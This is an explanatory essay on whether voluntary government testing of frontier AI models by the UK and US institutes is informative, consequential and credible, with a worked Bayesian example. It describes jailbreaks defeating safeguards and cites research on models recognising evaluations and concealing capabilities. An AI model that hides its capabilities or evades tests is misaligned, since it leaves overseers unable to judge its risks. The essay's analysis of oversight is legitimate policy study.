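# Can voluntary, non-binding government evaluations of AI models be meaningful?

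## Government testing of AI models and the agreements behind it

Since November 2023 the British and American governments have each run an institute that tests advanced AI models from private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before the public can use them. The companies take part under voluntary agreements. No law requires them to submit a model to either institute or to act on what the testers find.

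Governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about viruses, so evaluators have to test it to find dangers that they cannot judge from its developer's intended use.

### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring developers use to try to stop a model from helping with dangerous acts, such as launching a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon.

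The simplest way to test a model is to ask it a set of questions. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, compared language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. It described such question sets as broad but shallow, and useful mainly for showing where to investigate further. A model that answers the questions well can still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work.

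Uplift studies address that gap. Testers compare what people can do with the model's help against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search, and the difference is the uplift. Getting the comparison right is hard. For an early study of cyberattacks, the security firm Trail of Bits broke an attack into separate tasks and scored language models on each one against the performance of experts. As the AI Safety Institute acknowledged, the study had no baseline for people working without a model, so it could not measure uplift directly. Methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the US standards agency, is a request for comments on a first draft, open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", since September 2026 the US government's preferred term for AI.)

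In other tests, the model acts as an agent, and testers give it tools, such as a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (the British body's current name) described an exercise in which its staff tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, practice networks built to be attacked. They left the models' internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it too.

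Experts also attack the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Before the end of 2023, the British institute and the company Faculty AI tried this on the language models of the day. Basic prompting bypassed the safeguards immediately. More sophisticated jailbreaks, or inputs that bypass safeguards, took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could carry them out.

Red-teaming tests a model's safeguards but is a poor way to measure its underlying ability, because a refusal to write attack code doesn't show whether the model could have written it. Evaluators therefore ask for versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In the cyber-range exercise, the British testers switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous behaviour. They could do this only because the developers treat the institute as a trusted testing partner. The resulting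 score measures the model's underlying ability, not what an ordinary customer could get out of it. To estimate the danger to the public, a tester needs to measure both the ability and the safeguards, and to know which version of the model produced each result.

All of this is evaluation in the narrow sense. The review is the whole government process around it, including who takes part, what the government reports and what follows. A rigorous evaluation can be part of a weak review, for example if nobody outside the company ever learns the result. The British institute acknowledged the limits of its own work from the start. In 2024 it wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", gave no warranty that its feedback was accurate, and took no responsibility for release decisions. It called itself a "secondary check", and it gives developers comments rather than a certificate.

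### The two institutes

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says this made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It argued that the state should test models because most evaluations of the best ones took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge about weapons and national security that only governments hold. The paper ruled out a regulatory role for the institute.

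On 14 February 2025, the UK government announced that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and given more weight to national security and crime. Its legal position did not change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before release, but note that it still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Its access also depends on the US government. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, then withdrawn the request. The institute has not asked for stronger powers. In *Towards technical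 best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the same month, it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The American institute dates from the same weeks. It grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement standards and is not a regulator. Then called the US AI Safety Institute, it reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute* puts its initial budget at $10 million and records the first joint British and American evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

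On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission to match. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* pointed out that the new name dropped the word "safety". The name changed again after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By October the centre was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The testing agreements and most of its public evaluations carry the older name, CAISI.

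CAISI works with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and elsewhere through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). People from more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST.

Not every government test depends on an agreement. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights openly by 27 July, so that anyone could download and run it. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. A government can test a public model like this without asking the developer. Agreements matter for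 models that are not public, and for versions without safeguards, which a developer would never sell. Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment evaluation, and it requires the developer's consent.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so five of the leading American developers had now signed.

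CAISI may evaluate the companies' models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so this is common but apparently not a fixed term of the agreements. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. This is useful because the people who know what a weapons programme or an attack on a power grid actually requires mostly cannot discuss it in an unclassified setting.

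CAISI also reported completing more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is good evidence that the arrangement operates and that companies hand over models early. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because the announcement does not list the models, separate tests before release from tests after it, or count the frontier models that CAISI did not see.

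NIST wrote that the agreements support information-sharing, "driving voluntary product improvements", and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. The improvements are voluntary, so when CAISI finds a weakness and reports it, the company decides whether to fix it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a similar arrangement, in which findings are used to strengthen safeguards "in partnership with AI companies". Neither government describes a test result that would delay a release.

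NIST added that the older partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives to CAISI and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding. The 2024 terms lasted less than two years and changed after a new administration gave CAISI new instructions. Changing a statute would have required a public vote in Congress.

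### Executive Order 14409

Axios noted reports from the day before the May announcement that the White House was considering something stronger, including pre-clearance of new models. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 did not go that far. The official text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", covers testing.

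Its opening sentence assigns the work to three officials, who had 60 days to carry it out: the secretary of the treasury; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the head of the Defense Department), acting through the director of the NSA; and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several others, including the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI, which had run the government's pre-deployment evaluations until then, is not named, and its parent agency, NIST, is only one of the parties to be consulted.

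Paragraph (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The officials must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government decides how much a company learns about its own model. The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read strictly, "determination" refers to the threshold, but the paragraph names nobody else to apply that threshold to a particular model, so the NSA director presumably does that too. Only cyber capability counts, so a model with alarming skill in biology but none in hacking would not be covered.

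Paragraph (b) tells the officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under this framework, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. They could also give the government access to a covered model, subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property and against insider leaks. Finally, they could work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that would receive a covered model early so they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

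News reports are often imprecise about when that access happens. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* is typical in describing companies as sharing previews with the government before models "are released to the public". Under the order, the government gets access for at most 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whatever the date of the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 July and to everyone else on 1 September. The government's access would begin on 1 June at the earliest, three months before the public release. If the public release were on 2 July instead, the gap would be about a month.

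The difference affects what testers can achieve, because trusted partners may already be running the model on real systems when the government's 30 days end. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the text. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and public release. If a developer plans no partner stage, the paragraph gives no date to count back from.

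Paragraph (c) provides that "nothing in this section" may be construed to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for developing or releasing new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not stop Congress from creating one, and section 5 of the order preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), omits the words "in this section", which makes the disclaimer look broader than it is. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company that thought officials had mishandled its model would have to rely on some other law or on a contract.

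The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Shortly before, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary were still open questions. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House declared the framework final on 3 August without publishing it. CAISI's agreements continue alongside the framework. NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks. An American developer with a new model may therefore deal with two sets of testers, one under NIST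 and one around the NSA.

### The question

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a set of proposals for strengthening the order, warned against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". The same warning can also be applied to the tests, since people outside the company and the government need a reason to believe that an evaluation is meaningful.

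There are three reasons to doubt that these evaluations can be meaningful. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide might stay away or submit less than the testers need. Findings are non-binding, so a company can release a model despite a damning report. The government that does the testing is also an interested party. Since June 2025, CAISI's duties from the Department of Commerce have included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. Those duties fit poorly with neutral measurement.

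These objections are separate claims, though people often combine them, and one can be wrong even if the others are right. A test can be honest and thorough even if it is voluntary, and a compulsory test can still be worthless if the evaluator wants a particular answer. A non-binding finding may still change what a company does if customers, insurers or a rival government learn of it.

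## What makes an evaluation meaningful

People who call a government evaluation meaningful may mean that it is informative, consequential, or credible. An evaluation is informative if a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to get a bad result. It is consequential if the result changes someone's decision, for example by leading a developer to delay a release or a bank to decide against buying the model. It is credible if people outside the company and the government have reason to believe the result.

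### How the three come apart

An accurate result can go unused. Suppose a government laboratory establishes that a model can plan a working attack on a water system, then classifies the finding and tells nobody who could act on it. The result reflects the risk, but it changes no decision, and outsiders cannot judge whether to believe it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, made a milder complaint about UK AISI in July 2026. According to the summary in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), UK AISI has world-class technical capacity but remains disconnected from regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

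A wrong result can change decisions as much as a correct one. If testers mistook harmless code for a working cyberweapon and the developer believed them, the model might never be released. People also act on findings before anyone has settled whether they are right. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access for all its customers after a US government directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a jailbreak, whose seriousness was still in dispute, as one of the grounds for the directive.

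A credible result can also tell outsiders little about danger. If several universities reran the British institute's microbiology questions and got the same score, outsiders would have good reason to believe it, but they still wouldn't know whether the model was useful in a laboratory.

Real cases are often mixed. The think tank CEPA wrote that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that they were all fixed before release. If this account is accurate, the evaluation was informative and consequential. But the account makes both the institute and the company look good, and readers can't verify it from the account alone.

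An evaluation can be credible even if some of its evidence stays confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for private audits of AI developers, points out that auditors in other industries read confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. But outsiders need some reason for trust beyond the word of the people involved, such as a known standard or a second body that can repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists found this missing from Executive Order 14409, which gives no outside expert a way to catch errors in the NSA director's decisions.

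A result is informative if it changes our estimate of how likely a model is to be safe, even if it doesn't settle the question. Raconteur, a business publication, reported an objection that safety institutes around the world use different methods, so their tests can't be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe. That may be right, but the results can still be informative. The lack of common methods does more harm to their credibility, because a reader can't tell whether a model did well or had an easy test.

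### The sceptical argument

The case against voluntary, non-binding government evaluations runs roughly like this:

1. Developers choose what to submit.
2. Nothing follows from a bad finding.
3. The government gains from some findings.
4. So the review shows nothing and changes nothing.

Developers' freedom to choose which models they submit can make voluntary evaluations less informative. Even if the tests are accurate for every model testers receive, those models may not be representative of the ones the public ends up using.

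The law gives some support to the objection that a bad finding has no consequences. CAISI cannot issue subpoenas, stop a release through the courts or compel disclosure, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warned of ending up with "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

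But a bad finding may still have an effect even if it doesn't guarantee action. The Next Web itself credits CAISI with reputational and political leverage. To show that evaluations have no effect without a legal duty, a sceptic would have to show that developers, customers and ministers ignore bad findings.

The government's interest in the result mainly damages an evaluation's credibility. An official with a stake in the answer may still report it honestly, but outsiders who can't check the work have reason to discount it. Two episodes reported in 2026 gave them more reason. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, described a request that staff at the American centre report informally to a White House office. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described a lawsuit over the unpublished testing framework. Neither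 episode shows that anyone altered a result. If the government's interests did affect what testers looked for or what officials reported, the review would also become less informative.

Using private evaluators wouldn't by itself make evaluations meaningful. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that private evaluators currently depend on the goodwill of a small group of frontier companies, which exposes them to industry capture.

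The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. The review "changes nothing" only if no bad finding ever leads anyone to act, so one flaw fixed because of a finding would refute that claim. Selective submission and a biased tester also don't imply that the review "shows nothing", because a partial or slanted result can still improve a reader's estimate of the risk. The size of the improvement depends on how selective the firms are and how biased the tester is.

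### A worked example

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The test flags 115 models, of which 70 are dangerous and 45 are safe. The other 885 pass, and 30 of them are dangerous.

Before the test, anyone looking at a model should have put its chance of being dangerous at 10%. After a pass the figure is 30 out of 885, or 3.4%. After a flag it is 70 out of 115, or 61%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a pass:

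P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.034

The test's value depends on the decision it informs. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does five units of harm and holding back a safe one does one unit. Holding a model back is then better if its chance of being dangerous is above one in six, or about 17%. Without the test, every model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so a sensible decision-maker releases all 1,000, which does 500 units of harm. With the test, the decision-maker holds back the 115 flagged models. The 30 missed models do 150 units of harm and the 45 safe models held back add 45, for a total of 195 units, which is 305 fewer than without the test.

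The table changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a flag | Harm avoided per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4% | 61% | 305 |
| Officials report half the flags as passes | 6.9% | 61% | 152.5 |
| Testers flag 30% of a disfavoured firm's safe models | 4.5% | 21% | 80 |
| Firms submit 90% of safe models and 50% of dangerous ones | 1.9% | 46% | 134.5 |
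| Every decision-maker ignores the result | 3.4% | 61% | 0 |

If officials report half the flagged models as passes, the passes include 35 dangerous models that the test caught as well as the 30 it missed. A model reported as passing then has a 6.9% chance of being dangerous. That is still below 10%, so a pass gives some reassurance, but less than half as much as before. This calculation assumes that officials choose which flags to hide at random and that the reader knows they hide half. A real reader wouldn't know that, and one who thinks the office might be honest or might be hiding half its flags can only put the chance between 3.4% and 6.9%. If officials hid every flag, a pass would leave the chance at 10% and the review would provide no information.

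Bias against a disfavoured firm mainly weakens flags as evidence of danger. Suppose 10% of that firm's models are dangerous too, but testers flag 30% of its safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, they flag 70 dangerous ones and 270 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 21% chance of being dangerous. That is about twice the starting figure, and just enough to justify holding the model back if, as assumed, releasing a dangerous model does five times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If it did only three times as much harm, the threshold would rise to 25%, and a sensible decision-maker would disregard the flags on that firm's models, including the correct ones.

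Selective submission is more deceptive, because it makes the figures look better. If firms submit 810 safe models and 50 dangerous ones, a submitted model has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous before the test and only a 1.9% chance after passing it. A government could publish an excellent record from these figures. Yet the test has caught 35 dangerous models, when it would have caught 70 if firms had submitted every model, and another 50 have reached the public untested.

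Knowing which models firms withheld is also informative. Of the 140 withheld models, 50 are dangerous, so each has a 36% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. Most are safe, and a refusal doesn't prove that a particular model is dangerous, but 36% is well above the 17% at which caution becomes worthwhile. In this example, if customers or officials could see which models firms had withheld and treated them like flagged ones, the harm avoided would rise from 134.5 units to 294.5, recovering most of what was lost from the original 305 when participation became voluntary.

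A test is useless, however accurate, if every decision-maker ignores the result. It can also be useless when they all take the result seriously. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model were 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one. A decision-maker would then hold back any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. A model that passed the test would still have a 3.4% chance, so the decision-maker would hold back every model whatever the result. For the worst risks, such as help with a biological weapon, a test that misses 30% of dangerous models may be too weak to clear any model for release, though the developer could still use a flag to decide where to look for problems.

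The example leaves out a lot. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, and danger comes in degrees. The most important omission is probably that a developer can use a list of flaws to fix a model before releasing it. An evaluation that leads to repairs can be worth more than the table shows.

### Accountability and the British institute

Political scientists use a related but stricter concept, accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European Union institutions, Bovens (2007) defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an agency and a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Later writers often shorten this to three conditions: information, debate and judgment. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship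 into much the same steps and includes rewards as well as penalties in the consequences.

These conditions only partly overlap with the three tests. Bovens's information condition requires an actor to report on its conduct, but an honest report of a bad test is still uninformative about risk. Debate helps credibility because outsiders have a reason to believe answers accepted by a forum that can question the actor. Judgment comes closest to consequence. A review can pass all three tests without any accountability, for instance if customers read a trustworthy result and buy from a rival, but the developer answers to nobody.

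Bovens held that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, but that these can include bad publicity as well as legal sanctions, and that the body receiving the account doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, can't enforce their recommendations but report to ministers or parliaments that can put pressure on the organisation concerned. Bovens called this "diagonal" accountability. He also accepted that an actor may take on the obligation to give an account voluntarily, as with a voluntary audit, but he didn't count it as accountability if the actor is free to give any account it likes.

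Like an audit office, UK AISI investigates and recommends but can't enforce. However, an audit office usually examines public bodies that already answer to ministers and parliament, while UK AISI examines private companies, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Ministers can embarrass a developer or propose a law, so the institute has some authority through them, though less than an auditor of government departments has.

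Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used Bovens's conditions in a wider assessment. He put the same six questions to six arrangements, among them American sentencing algorithms, the EU's AI Act and UK AISI, and rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. His ratings for UK AISI, as things stood in early 2026, were these:

| Dimension | What it asks | Rating | Rost's main grounds |
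|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can those affected accept the public reasons for decisions? | Strained | Ministers created the institute without legislation, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months |
| Accountability | Do information, debate and judgment all work? | Adequate | The institute publishes reports and Parliament scrutinises it, but no rule requires anyone to disclose a developer's refusal |
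| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or halt the AI system? | Failing | The institute can't require changes or block a release |
| Non-domination | Can affected people contest decisions? | Strained | Developers can withdraw cooperation, and the narrower remit leaves out many civil society concerns |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the right level? | Adequate | The institute shares its tools and works with other countries, though that network has weakened |
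| Institutional resilience | Could the arrangement survive a shock? | Strained | It has no statutory basis, and nothing would replace it |

In the worked example, withholding a model is strong evidence only if people know about it, but in Britain a developer can withhold one without Parliament or the public finding out.

The ratings need to be treated with care because Rost designed the framework, chose the cases and made every judgment alone. He wrote that another analyst could reasonably disagree, especially between "adequate" and "strained", and offered the patterns he found as hypotheses for several raters to test. He flagged three ratings as borderline, none of them for UK AISI, but at least two of his ratings for the institute also look open to dispute.

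One is accountability, where most of the evidence for "adequate" concerns how the institute answers to Parliament and the public. The case for that rating is much weaker if accountability means developers answering to the institute, because a developer can refuse to explain itself and faces no formal consequences. Under Rost's own guidelines, the grade is "failing" when any of Bovens's three conditions is absent. Informal consequences, such as bad publicity, might justify the "adequate" rating, but he doesn't base it on them.

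Rost's grade of "failing" for corrigibility may be too harsh. Under the guidelines, an arrangement is graded "strained" if correction happens mainly through voluntary compliance, which fairly describes a developer fixing flaws that UK AISI has found. Rost gave "strained" to the companies' own voluntary safety commitments because companies can correct themselves, and adding an outside tester can hardly make correction less likely. The low grade does accurately reflect that the institute has no power to require fixes.

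More power would not address Rost's concern that a model able to conceal its capabilities could undermine a compulsory test as well as a voluntary one. He cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with close to 80% accuracy. In the worked example, if concealment cut the detection rate from 70% to 35%, the chance that a model that passed was dangerous would rise from 3.4% to 7.1%, whether or not the law required the test.

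## Voluntary participation and what developers can hold back

A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI or UK AISI commits to having some of its models tested. It still decides which models to hand over, in what version, when and for how long, and it can pull out later. Outsiders notice when a company refuses to sign but are much less likely to notice these smaller decisions.

### What the developer decides

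A company that signs a voluntary agreement can still choose which of its models to submit. It might submit its flagship but hold back a specialised model for cyber work, or submit every model it plans to sell but none that only its own staff use. It may withhold a model because it fears leaks, even if it has nothing to hide. The model it most wants to protect is probably its most capable one, which is also the one testers most need to see. Companies do sometimes share unreleased models, since NIST counted some among CAISI's evaluations.

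The version tested matters because developers keep changing a model up to its release and afterwards. More training can add abilities, and a new tool can let a model carry out an attack it could previously only describe. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings lapse once their underlying assumptions are no longer true. Without such a rule, a developer could submit an early version, improve it, and still truthfully tell customers that the government had tested the model.

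A short testing period weakens evidence that a model is safe more than evidence that it is dangerous. If testers get a model to break into a network within three days, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be unable to do it or they may have needed more time. Executive Order 14409 caps the government's early access at 30 days and sets no minimum.

Much of this depends on terms the public can't read. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers that give outside assessors private information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can strongly influence when the assessors work, what they examine and what they publish. A government has more bargaining power than these private assessors, but its terms are no easier to check. NIST's announcement only summarised the CAISI agreements, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains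 hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published its framework after officials had finished it.

The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the CAISI agreements are commitments rather than contracts and that companies can withdraw at any time. If that is right, testers have a reason not to antagonise a company whose next model they want to see, even if the company never threatens to leave.

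### Who takes part

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in CAISI's programme in May 2026. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The Next Web pointed out that before joining, the three companies had released their models to the public without any such review.

That left Meta, which the administration was pressing to submit its models, according to a New York Times report relayed by Reuters on 23 June 2026 in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) called Meta the lone holdout among major American developers, and *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department. The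 quotation in the title of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that a deal was close. In September Meta signed a different voluntary document, the White House accord described below. That accord provides for private auditors, so signing it didn't commit Meta to giving CAISI anything.

Whether Meta was the only major company without an agreement depends on which companies count as major. Amazon was not among the five companies with agreements either, although the 2023 White House commitments named its Titan model alongside GPT-4 as part of the industry's frontier.

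All five companies are American. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American agency that works with the NSA, so testers usually have to wait for Chinese models to be released, as they did with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't hold back much about the model itself, because testers can run it for as long as they like and retrain it to remove the safeguards. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so discovering a danger at that point can only help potential victims prepare. The developer's consent to early testing therefore matters even more for open-weight models than for models the company could later withdraw or patch.

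### The record of voluntary promises

In July 2023, before either institute existed, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies later signed up. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and protecting their model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

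The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing non-public information with government, because of their testing agreements with the American institute. The other 14 showed no public evidence of sharing such information.

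These figures don't measure how many promises the companies kept. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and a company might have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. Some high scores are too generous. The average for watermarking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because many of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The scores also can't show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done without the promise. Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments, since nobody had set up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public.

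Companies with higher scores seem more likely to cooperate. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Four of those six now have agreements with CAISI. The companies that volunteer for testing may therefore be the ones that least need the pressure, and their good behaviour is a poor guide to how a less willing company would behave.

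Britain had trouble getting early access even from these companies. Around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of new models before release. The following April, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not let the British institute test their models before release, while Google DeepMind had allowed something close to that. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

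Access has improved a lot since then. The institute's later work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5 suggests that at least two of the three companies were late rather than unwilling. But the promise had no deadline, so it was hard to say when a late company had broken it.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The agreement is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

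Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* summarises its four points, all voluntary, as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. In more detail, each company is to:

1. put "robust internal controls" on its frontier models;
2. monitor the models' capabilities and behaviour internally, with staff who have enough authority to stop a model from hacking into other systems;
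3. work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work;
4. set up a committee of its board to review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

The companies also played a large part in writing the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, added that he circulated a draft before the meeting and that Huang helped gather support. A text that one signatory drafts and the others have to accept within days is unlikely to require much that they weren't already willing to do.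 Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had already promised them.

Even so, two of the companies at the meeting, Microsoft and Amazon, didn't sign. The list of signatories differs from CAISI's in both directions:

| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since August 2024 | Signed |
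| Anthropic | Since August 2024 | Signed |
| Google | Since May 2026 | Signed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Since May 2026 | Signed |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Attended, did not sign |
| Meta | Still negotiating in June 2026 | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not among the five in May 2026 | Signed |
| Amazon | Not among the five in May 2026 | Attended, did not sign |

Opinions of the accord depended largely on what people thought of self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards an industry standard but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. The accord itself allows that "it may make sense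 to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

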